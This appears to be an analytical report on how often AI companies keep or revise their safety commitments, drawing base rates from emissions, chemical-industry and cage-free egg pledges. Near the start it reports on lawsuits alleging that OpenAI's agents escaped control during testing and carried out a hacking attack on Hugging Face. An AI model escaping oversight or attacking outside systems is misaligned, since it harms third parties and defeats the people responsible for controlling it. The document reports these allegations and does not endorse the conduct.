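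Even if California proved all three violations, the fines could not exceed $3 million. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion.

### The Hugging Face lawsuits

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which had looked like an obvious first case for the law. Most of the incidents that a company must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack seems to have caused none of these. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

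Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on November 16. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

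Part of the state's case is that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out.

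The state wants a court order, the return of profits and $2,500 for each violation. That is far less per violation than under SB 53, but a deceptive statement can reach many people. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the penalties would total $250 million.

Private groups have sued as well:

- **Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology**, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, as Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported. It argues that the attack broke California's computer crime law. It also relies on a new state law that bars developers from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
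- **Four other nonprofits**, including Public Citizen, brought a wider case in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order and not for money.

OpenAI could lose the computer crime case even if it had never published a framework, so the result would be weak evidence of whether courts will enforce safety commitments. The state's claim about misleading assurances is a better test.

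The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can examine companies' statements about safety without a special AI law, though an investigation does not establish that anyone was misled.

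### How a legal duty changes a forecast

A legal duty makes a breach more expensive, but how much more depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready, and there is a 20% chance that regulators would prove a violation. At California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $200,000, far less than the gain. For a company with $30 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum is $900 million, so the expected fine would be $180 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but even if they imposed a third of it, the expected fine would be $60 million, which is still more than the gain.

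California's SB 53 may still deter companies in other ways. A lawsuit can force them to hand over internal documents. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general, which makes a hidden breach more likely to come out. These are reasons to raise the probability that a company will follow a rule somewhat when the rule is legally binding, but not to assume it will comply just because a breach is illegal.

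The law should have a larger effect on silent edits. Publishing a justification takes a company almost no effort, and anyone with both versions of the framework can spot the violation if it is missing. Companies will probably explain most changes to their binding frameworks that they acknowledge are material. Forecasters have less reason to expect explanations for changes to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI treats as separate from its binding framework.

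The laws may also lead companies to promise less, which can make the laws look more effective than they are. Suppose a company has made ten promises and would keep six of them without any law. It puts the five it is surest of keeping in its compliance document and leaves the other five in its voluntary policy. It then keeps all five binding promises and one of the voluntary ones. Its rate is 100% for binding promises and 20% for voluntary ones, but it has kept the same six promises it would have kept without the law. A forecaster who expected the law to raise the rate for other promises to 100% would therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

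A forecaster should first check which document contains the promise, then whether the wording requires anything definite. A binding rule to keep risk at "acceptable" levels is easy to satisfy when the company decides what is acceptable, so a voluntary rule with a number in it may be more informative, even though the company is more likely to break it.

From January 2027, California will publish yearly reports on the safety incidents and employee complaints it has reviewed. The reports could eventually help establish base rates, but the state must anonymize them, so they won't settle a question about a particular company.

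The laws could also change. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. A forecasting question that runs beyond 2026 should state how it will resolve if Congress agrees, because following their own frameworks could then become voluntary for companies again.

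## How often voluntary pledges are kept in other industries

Too few AI safety pledges have come due to give a reliable base rate. Other industries have made thousands of voluntary pledges, and researchers and campaigners have tracked some of them to their deadlines. The best records cover pledges about carbon emissions, chemical plants and eggs.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, Nature Climate Change, 2025) looked for the results at 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It relied mainly on what the companies had told CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data.

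The researchers counted 633 companies (61%) that met their targets and 88 (8%) that missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target or moved it to a later date. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which promised in 2017 to cut its carbon intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, the airline's financial statements did not mention that target, and Finnair had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

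The researchers could check 117 of the companies whose targets vanished, all of which had aimed to cut their total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed their targets. Only 12% of the companies that reported a result missed theirs. If the 63% applies to all the vanished targets, about 72% of the 1,041 companies met their targets, compared with 88% of those that reported a result.

These companies faced almost no consequences for failure. Lu and colleagues found news coverage of only three of the 88 missed targets, and all three companies had already admitted the miss in their own sustainability reports. Share prices, environmental ratings and the tone of press coverage did not noticeably worsen. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage and pleased the agencies that rate companies on their environmental record. No regulator enforced the targets, since most countries had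 weak disclosure rules or none. The researchers' agreement with CDP also barred them from naming the companies whose targets had vanished.

Companies are rewarded for setting such targets and not penalized for missing them, so the spread of these targets is unsurprising. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had one by 2025, and judges many of these targets to be at risk.

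### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but required no specific results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members graded themselves each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

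King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities had to report to the US government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what a facility of its size and type would normally emit.

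Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than other companies, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have claimed a large reduction. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably did not cause it.

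A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some scholars find voluntary pollution programmes in general quite effective, while others argue "with equal conviction" that they are useless or harmful.

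### Did any voluntary programme work?

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimated that it cut serious accidents at members' plants by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. They attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to cost. Preventing accidents mostly takes managers' attention and saves money on insurance and liability, while reducing pollution takes expensive equipment, and the law did not require companies to control some of the chemicals.

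The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is shaky. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 against 1.12. The benefit appears only in a statistical model, which estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. The main results are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and a different method that matched members' plants with similar outsiders put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme tightened its checks in 2005 by requiring every member to get independent certification, but *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no significant effect on accidents.

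The American nuclear industry offers a more convincing mechanism, because a company that ignored its peers could have its plant shut down. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects its members' plants. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox recount that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, though the evidence is a case study without a comparison group.

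King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective self-regulation programmes discipline their members through either the threat of regulation or pressure from nongovernmental organizations.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups applied that kind of pressure to the food industry. More than 2,700 companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, most of them by 2025, according to *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025).

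Early fulfillment of cage-free egg pledges exceeded forecasts. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, according to Sarfas (2025), *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* gives the number of companies in that count as 1,147. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds animal welfare work, had reported a researcher's conclusion that just under half of companies making new animal welfare pledges would follow through. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* cites one estimate of 60% and another of 48% to 84%.

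But the 92% comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups that campaign for the pledges, and it gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a giant supermarket. Companies that chose early deadlines had probably also found the change easiest. Several of the largest buyers had until 2025, and they did much worse:

- **Walmart** announced that it would probably miss its goal. In its 2022 fiscal year, cage-free eggs had made up only 20% of shell egg sales at its US stores, WATTAgNet reported.
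- **Kroger and Target** also backed away from their pledges.
- **Albertsons and Marriott** continued to publish their progress but quietly removed the promise to reach 100%.
- **HP Hood, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods** removed their policies altogether, according to Sustainable Food Business.

Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) reported that about 48% of American egg production was cage-free in March 2026, after the main deadline for cage-free pledges had passed. Supermarkets, which sell more than half the country's eggs, were largely to blame for the shortfall.

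The companies cited bird flu, high prices and weak demand. Bollard and Buckland, who support the campaigns, reply that cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen. In Chicago, Target charged $1.70 more for its cheapest cage-free eggs than for its cheapest caged eggs. In neighboring Michigan, which bans caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for the same price as caged eggs in Chicago.

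Public tracking seems to have made companies more open, but its effect on their conduct is uncertain. The charity Compassion in World Farming publishes EggTrack, a yearly report that names companies and their progress. According to FMCG Magazine's *The demise of the cage is inevitable*, 63% of tracked companies reported progress in 2020 and 71% in 2021. Approaching deadlines could explain the rise equally well, since Compassion in World Farming (2019) had already found that companies reported more as their deadlines neared. There are also no untracked companies for comparison.

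Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, is a more direct example of what pressure can achieve. In late 2024 it postponed its deadline from 2025 to 2032 and did not commit to regular updates. According to Vox, after a year of protests at its headquarters and advertisements during the Super Bowl, the company agreed to yearly reports and a target every two years, but it did not restore the 2025 deadline.

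About a dozen states have restricted caged eggs, and the Star Tribune attributes the growth of cage-free farming largely to those laws. Mendez compared countries in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* and estimated that each extra pledge raised the share of hens in cage-free housing by 0.035 percentage points, or 3.5 points for every 100 pledges if the effect stays constant. The estimated effect of legislation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pledges therefore probably had some effect of their own, but selling only cage-free eggs where the law requires it does not count as keeping a voluntary pledge.

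### Who chooses to promise

Companies choose which voluntary pledges to make, and they have an incentive to promise what they already planned to do. This selection makes the share of pledges kept a poor guide to whether companies will keep promises that require real change.

Suppose 100 companies sign a pledge. Of the 60 that had already planned to do the work, 57 finish it. Of the 40 that had not, 12 finish it. The overall success rate is 69%, but a forecaster who knows that a company would have to change its plans to keep the pledge should start from 30%, the rate for the second group.

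Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that chemical companies were more likely to join the industry's Responsible Care programme if a larger share of their pollution consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required them to cut. The programme's pollution code cost these companies little extra, and joining brought good publicity.

Pledges can also attract poor performers. The dirty companies that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care may have joined partly for protection, since membership made them harder to tell apart from cleaner ones. A pledge that attracts such companies will be kept less often than one that attracts companies already doing what it requires. It therefore helps to know what each signatory was doing when it signed.

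### A starting range for an AI pledge

Suppose an AI company promises to publish an outside audit of its security by a fixed date. No law requires the audit, and the company faces no penalty for missing the date. The emissions targets are the closest match to this promise, because they also had a date, relied on companies' own reporting and carried no penalty.

The first row of the table restates the study's results as 100 typical pledges. The second row removes 30 successes to correct for selection, assuming that about half the successful companies would have made the cuts anyway. No study has measured that share, so a forecaster should try other values.

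| | Met | Missed and reported | Vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pledges | 61 (61%) | 8 (8%) | 31 (31%) |
| The 70 that required a change of plan | 31 (44%) | 8 (11%) | 31 (44%) |

A reasonable starting range for the audit is therefore 0.44 to 0.61, with the lower end applying to a company that had no such plans. The top of the range is close to the 60% of Seoul signatories that had published a safety framework by December 2025.

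Vanished targets outnumbered reported misses by nearly four to one. A forecaster who gives the promised audit a 0.5 chance of happening should therefore put about 0.4 on the company dropping or postponing it without clearly saying so, and only 0.1 on an acknowledged failure. Leaving out the vanished targets would raise the forecast that a pledge is met from 0.61 to 0.88. If only 61% of pledges are met, a forecast of 0.88 gets an average Brier score of 0.31, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.61 (lower is better).

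The range rises to 0.61 to 0.72 if a pledge counts as kept whenever the company did the work, whether or not it published the results. This assumes that 37% of the vanished targets were met, based on the rate among the 117 that the researchers could check.

The egg pledges show why neither range should be treated as precise. Companies fulfilled 92% of those due by 2024, but by June 2025 they had fulfilled only a little over half of all pledges ever made, some of which were not yet due.

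### Where the comparison is weak

An emissions target falls due on a known date, but many AI promises apply only if a model becomes dangerous enough. For those promises, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance that this happens. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold this year, and the company has a 50% chance of keeping its promise in that case, the promise has a 15% chance of being kept, a 15% chance of being broken and a 70% chance of not being tested this year.

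AI also has far fewer leading companies, and watchdogs compare each new version of the main AI frameworks with the last. Hundreds of emissions targets could disappear unnoticed among a thousand, but AI companies' promises will probably disappear that way less often and end more often in an open revision or a public dispute.

Because AI companies have few rivals, each company's decisions also depend on what the others do. If one drops a safeguard, its competitors may fall behind by keeping theirs, so several companies could break their promises together. A supermarket, by contrast, loses little by keeping its egg pledge after a rival breaks one. Nuclear power also had few companies, but regulation limited the competition between them.

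Finally, the cost of keeping an AI promise can jump within months. Food companies had up to a decade to replace their suppliers, and the extra cost of production was small and fairly predictable. Even so, several cited a bird flu outbreak when they backed away from their pledges. A promise to pause training could cost an AI company almost nothing at first, then billions of dollars soon after a rival releases a better model. The range of 0.44 to 0.61 may be reasonable for a promise to publish an audit, but even its lower end is probably too high for a promise to stop work for many months.

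## Which features of a commitment predict reversal

A forecaster can start with a base rate from other industries but then has to adjust it for the AI promise in question. Classifying AI promises by the same rules as those in other industries helps show which features justify an adjustment.

### Coding the cases

Each row of the table is a promise that came due, or that the company changed before it was due. The table leaves out goals, expectations and promises only to try, which excludes most of the 2023 White House commitments. The Seoul promise to publish a framework has one row for all twenty signatories, and the counts below exclude that row unless noted.

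- **Cost** is low if the company only had to write something. It is medium if the company had to run tests, add safeguards or briefly delay a product. It is high if the company had to stop work, hold back a major model, commit a large share of its resources or give up a market.
- **Wording** is precise if the promise turns on a number, a date or a plain act. It is loose if the promise turns on a judgement, such as what counts as "material", or omits something essential, such as a deadline.
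- **Checkable** means that public evidence would settle whether the company complied. "Partly" means that outsiders depend on what the company reports.
- **Competition** records whether the company gave competition as a reason for the change or wrote it into the new text.
- **Legal force** records whether a law or contract bound the company to the text at the time.

An asterisk marks a row where a reasonable reader could choose a different code.

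| Company | Promise | Cost | Wording | Checkable | Competition | Legal force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Low | Precise | Yes | No | No | 12 of 20 published, at least one late |
| xAI | Finish its draft framework by May 2025 | Low | Precise | Yes | No | No | Kept late |
| xAI | Release no model that lies half the time on a set test | Medium | Precise | Yes | No | No | Reinterpreted* |
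| Google | Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low | Loose | Yes | No | No | Kept or kept late* |
| Google | Re-evaluate a model after a "material increase in performance" | Medium | Loose | No | No | Unclear | No clear answer* |
| Google | Pause if safeguards are not ready | High | Loose | No | Yes | No | Revised* |
| Google | Build no weapons | High | Precise | Partly | Yes | No | Quietly revised |
| Meta | Stop developing a model at its Critical level | High | Precise | No | Not known | Unclear | Revised |
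| OpenAI | Allow no military use | High | Precise | Partly | No | No | Quietly revised |
| OpenAI | Give a fifth of its computing power to one safety effort | High | Loose | No | No | No | Reinterpreted |
| OpenAI | Release only models scored medium or lower | High | Precise | Partly | Yes | No | Revised* |
| OpenAI | Test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Medium | Precise | Partly | No | No | Quietly revised |
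| OpenAI | Add misalignment safeguards to models rated High for hacking | Medium | Loose* | No | No | Disputed | Reinterpreted |
| OpenAI | Halt a Critical model until safeguards are specified | High | Loose | No | No | No | Probably kept* |
| Anthropic | Define the next safety level's tests in advance | Medium | Precise | Yes | No | No | Openly revised |
| Anthropic | Protect model weights from skilled insiders | Medium | Precise | No | No | No | Openly revised |
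| Anthropic | Release Claude Opus 4 only with ASL-3 safeguards | Medium | Loose | Partly | No | No | Kept |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | High | Precise | No | Yes | No | Openly revised |
| Anthropic | Make a safety case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Medium | Precise | Partly | No | No | Quietly revised |
| Anthropic | Keep two limits on military use | High | Precise | Partly | No | Contract | Kept* |

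Companies revised ten of the nineteen single-company promises and reinterpreted three, a total of 68%. That is not a base rate, because most of these promises became well known when something went wrong. If the same companies kept another 40 promises that nobody wrote about, the share would be 13 of 59, or 22%.

### Cost

No company rewrote a promise that was easy to keep. xAI finished its framework late, Google arguably published its report late, and eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no framework in METR's December 2025 count. Companies seem to delay or neglect easy promises, perhaps because missing a deadline is less trouble than publicly changing it.

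Commitments that could stop work on a model or hold back its release fared much worse. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had one, and all four weakened it. OpenAI's pledge of computing power, the only commitment to a fixed amount of resources, was eventually reinterpreted.

Among promises that required more than writing, the size of the cost made little difference. Companies revised or reinterpreted seven of the nine high-cost promises and six of the eight medium-cost ones. The high-cost count falls to five if Google's pause rule survives in substance and OpenAI's new release rule is a clarification. On the strictest reading, which also treats the two promises coded as kept as not kept, companies kept none of the nine.

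A burdensome rule also gives a company a reason to conclude that its models fall below the rule's threshold. Anthropic's old policy created this pressure, but according to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky did not think it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. If a company did give in to the pressure, its promise would look untested and would not appear in the table.

The main counterexample is Anthropic, which refused to drop its two limits on military use even though it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI's conduct with Astra is a weaker counterexample because the delay lasted only weeks. Mistral is the opposite kind of counterexample, because it never published a framework though doing so would have been a small burden.

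### Wording

Companies revised nine of the twelve precise promises but only one of the seven loose ones. This is probably because a company that doesn't want to keep a precise promise has little choice except to change it, while it can often satisfy a loose one by choosing a convenient reading.

In defending GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI read its misalignment rule as applying only to models with long-range autonomy. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Under this reading, the company could avoid the safeguards without a reliable test of whether they were required. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the rule's wording was not ambiguous.

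If they are right, the table should code that promise as precise. Companies would then have reinterpreted two of thirteen precise promises (15%) and one of six loose ones (17%), which is almost the same rate. The evidence that loose wording makes reinterpretation more likely therefore depends heavily on how this one promise is coded. Google's disputes over its late report and its Deep Think update offer some further support for that claim, because both were about what the text required. Precise promises would still be revised more often than loose ones, at nine of thirteen compared with one of six.

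Both results have another weakness. Wording looks looser once people have argued about it, so anyone who codes it after the dispute will tend to find the expected pattern. A better study would have people rate each text before they learn the outcome.

xAI's limit on dishonesty is the clearest exception, since the company found an unwritten exemption to a numerical rule. Google's promise to pause is an exception of the opposite sort. It was already loose, because it let Google take other measures instead, and Google weakened it anyway.

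A commitment's wording is most useful to a forecaster for dividing the probability of failure between revision and a dispute over what the text means. If a burdensome promise has a 60% chance of not surviving, most of that 60% should go to revision when the text is precise. More of it should go to a dispute when the text is loose, and the forecasting question then needs to name who will decide whether the promise was kept.

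### Checking and getting caught

Companies revised or reinterpreted two of the four promises that outsiders could fully check, five of the seven that they could partly check, and six of the eight that they could not check. This modest difference may reflect cost rather than verifiability, because none of the nine high-cost promises was fully checkable.

Verifiability also affects which broken promises outsiders discover. Suppose companies break 30 of 100 checkable promises and 50 of 100 uncheckable ones, and outsiders discover 90% of the checkable breaches and 20% of the uncheckable ones. The public record will contain 27 broken checkable promises and 10 broken uncheckable ones. The checkable promises will look almost three times as unreliable, although companies kept more of them.

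The table probably overrepresents reversals that are easy to detect. Ten of its thirteen reversals are edits to published documents, which anyone with both versions can find. The table contains no case of a company secretly ignoring a rule about training, but such a case would be very hard to discover.

Little direct evidence shows that checking on companies changes their conduct. xAI's next disputed model scored just under the limit on dishonesty. The company may have adjusted the model to comply, or the score may be chance. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of AI companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he has an obvious interest in thinking so and gave no example of a changed decision.

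### Rivals

Of the two best-known competitor clauses, OpenAI's lets it relax safeguards that normally apply, while Anthropic's current rules create a duty to delay only in particular circumstances. OpenAI must announce when it uses its exception, so outsiders would know, but Anthropic can continue without announcing that its duty to delay does not apply.

No company seems to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. A company that can edit the whole text of its commitment, as Anthropic did in 2026, has little need for an escape clause, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the commitment will be kept.

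A company can also reaffirm a promise while making it easier to escape. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. But in the same version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic quietly widened the competitor clause.

Companies cited competition in four of the ten revisions, all of them to high-cost promises. When they went back on medium-cost promises, they gave technical reasons or none. This fits the idea that competition matters most when a promise is expensive to keep. But a company's stated reason is poor evidence of its real one, and blaming a rival is more comfortable than admitting that a promise was unwise.

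The dates only partly support one Future of Life Institute reviewer's judgment that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google softened its pause rule in February 2025 and OpenAI revised its framework that April, well before Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026. Meta replaced its rule six weeks later, so it could have been following Anthropic's example, though there is no public evidence that it was. Companies also copy one another's stronger policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first.

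By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if their rivals did too. Akash, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes one such statement, in which a company expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is unlikely because, according to the same statement, training is easy to conceal and any company that secretly continued could take the lead. Forecasters should treat the condition in such a promise as very unlikely to be met.

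Anthropic's conduct provides two counterexamples. It did not wait for rivals before its November 2026 delay. It also refused the Pentagon's terms in February, even though a willing rival made refusal harder. xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use", according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

### Law and contracts

The table can't show whether legal force prevents reversals, because hardly any of the promises were legally binding. No revision in the table clearly changed a text that the company was legally required to follow, although Meta's might have, since California's Senate Bill 53 was in effect by then. The only promise written into a contract was Anthropic's two military limits, which survived. But the other party to the contract was demanding their removal, so the contract can hardly explain why Anthropic kept them.

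### Timing

Three of the ten revisions, all by Anthropic, came shortly before the old rule would have applied or when it was close to applying. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests 52 days before releasing its first ASL-3 model, and narrowed its security standard eight days before that release. It removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after writing that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out.

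Chance is an unlikely explanation for the eight-day gap. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between the first version and the release. If the dates had been random, there would have been about a 4% chance of at least one revision falling in the last eight days. But a company learns most about a rule's faults when it prepares to apply it, so an innocent revision may come just as late as a self-serving one.

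Anthropic may also look worse here because it discloses more. It dates its versions and publishes its doubts about particular models, so outsiders can compare the two. A company that disclosed neither could make the same edit without anyone noticing the timing.

The pattern has clear exceptions. OpenAI expected to rewrite its framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra Critical under the old text. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, though it had narrowed that threshold in July. Google and OpenAI dropped their military limits when no known deadline was approaching.

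It still makes sense to lower a forecast when a company says a model is close to a threshold, especially if the question covers only the next month.

### Departures and outside attention

The departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May 2024 are the best example of staff changes accompanying a reversal. They are better seen as a symptom than a cause, because Leike said his team had already been short of computing power. Outsiders can learn from such departures that a company is failing to keep a promise they can't check. However, OpenAI broke up, or at least reorganized, its Preparedness team a month before it slowed work on Astra. Departures therefore justify investigating further but changing a forecast only slightly.

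The size of a safety team may be more informative. AIWI lists accounts by former xAI employees that xAI's safety team had two or three people. Former employees may have grievances, but a team that small would help explain why the company missed deadlines and released a model that exceeded its own limit.

Companies have rarely undone a change because of outside attention. Reporters quickly noticed when Google edited its weapons rule and OpenAI edited its military rule, but neither company restored the old version. The July 2026 index recommended that Anthropic and Google reverse their retreats from commitments on pausing, and neither seems to have done so by early December.

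Public attention before a decision may do more to preserve a commitment than attention afterward, as Anthropic's limits on military use suggest. But it can't be sufficient, because the company dropped its promise to pause in the same week, under much of the same scrutiny.

Gradual changes can also go unnoticed. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter of METR, who liked the new policy's emphasis on reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises in steps too small to cause alarm.

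### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest recent comparison of these companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies, organized it under 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded the areas that matched their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

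Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. (One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 falls just below the 2.3 needed.)

The wording behind the index's finding that the top four had all weakened promises to stop is as follows:

| Company | Grade for its framework | Earlier text | Later text |
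|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay only under conditions that depend on rivals |
| OpenAI | C+ | Release only models scored medium or lower | Halt a Critical model until safeguards are specified; relax requirements if a rival does |
| Google DeepMind | C | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | A response "may involve" a hold, then no commitment |
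| Meta | C- | "Stop" at the Critical level; "Do not release" at High | "Develop with Mitigations"; "Deploy with mitigations" |

Google weakened its commitment a great deal just by changing "would" to "may". Meta's change is the plainest reversal, because Meta can now continue with a model it once would have had to stop. The OpenAI comparison is less fair, because the old rule is about release and the new one is about development. OpenAI did loosen its release rule, but the two quoted passages don't show by how much.

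The grades poorly predict which company will reverse a promise. Anthropic has the highest grade and four of the table's ten revisions, while xAI has a failing grade and none of the revisions. A company that writes many detailed rules earns credit for them but also has more rules to revise.

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul. Axios' report includes no other company's reply, so it doesn't give the four companies' response to the finding about pauses. Those four and Z.ai completed the institute's survey. xAI did not return it, for the first time since the first edition.

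The Future of Life Institute says it designed the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and it does not claim to be a neutral observer. In a 2025 institute release, Tegmark called legally binding standards "the only solution". One of the index's 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These views could affect the grades, and Axios notes that several reviewers share them. They matter much less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

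### Records of changes

The Midas Project keeps a more continuous record on Watchtower, a public dashboard that lists changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Its staff compare a company's rules with earlier versions and with what the company released. They sometimes ask the company for an explanation, as they did with Google over Deep Think. Gallagher divides the recent failures into cases where companies evaded, ignored or changed the rules.

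Those categories roughly match reinterpretation, breach and revision, but none covers promises that companies kept. Watchtower is therefore useful for finding cases and settling forecasting questions, but it can't show how often promises are kept. It also depends on people continuing to maintain it. According to the index, AI Lab Watch, another tracker of AI companies' safety work, was last updated in September 2025.

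Automated archives avoid part of this problem because they save every version, whether or not anyone complains. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection checked 141 documents from 48 AI services twice a day from September 2023 to December 2025. A newer Open Terms Archive collection has followed 56 documents from 12 services since November 2025. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial tracker, covers 59 AI platforms and flagged a restructuring of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026.

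These archives mostly hold terms of service, privacy policies and rules for customers, so they are well suited to catching another silent edit like OpenAI's removal of its military ban, but less suited to tracking safety frameworks. They also can't show whether a company follows an unchanged rule. A researcher could use them to count how many limits on use survived each year, including limits that never attracted attention.

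### What the missing cases would change

The nineteen promises come from only five companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic made twelve of them. The ten revisions came from only about eight separate decisions, because OpenAI and Anthropic each changed two of the listed promises in a single rewrite. One company's habits, or the events of a single month, could therefore look like a general pattern.

The largest gap in the evidence is promises that companies kept. Suppose a fuller search found 20 that nobody had reported, all precise and easy to keep, such as promises to publish a document by a certain date. The finding about difficulty would become stronger, because companies would have reversed none of the 22 easy promises and 13 of the other 17. The finding about wording would become much weaker, because the share of precise promises that companies revised would fall from 75% to 28%, compared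 with 14% of loose ones. Forecasters should therefore rely first on how hard a promise is to keep, and use wording mainly to predict how a hard promise will fail.

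## Forecasting from incentives and forecasting from stated intentions

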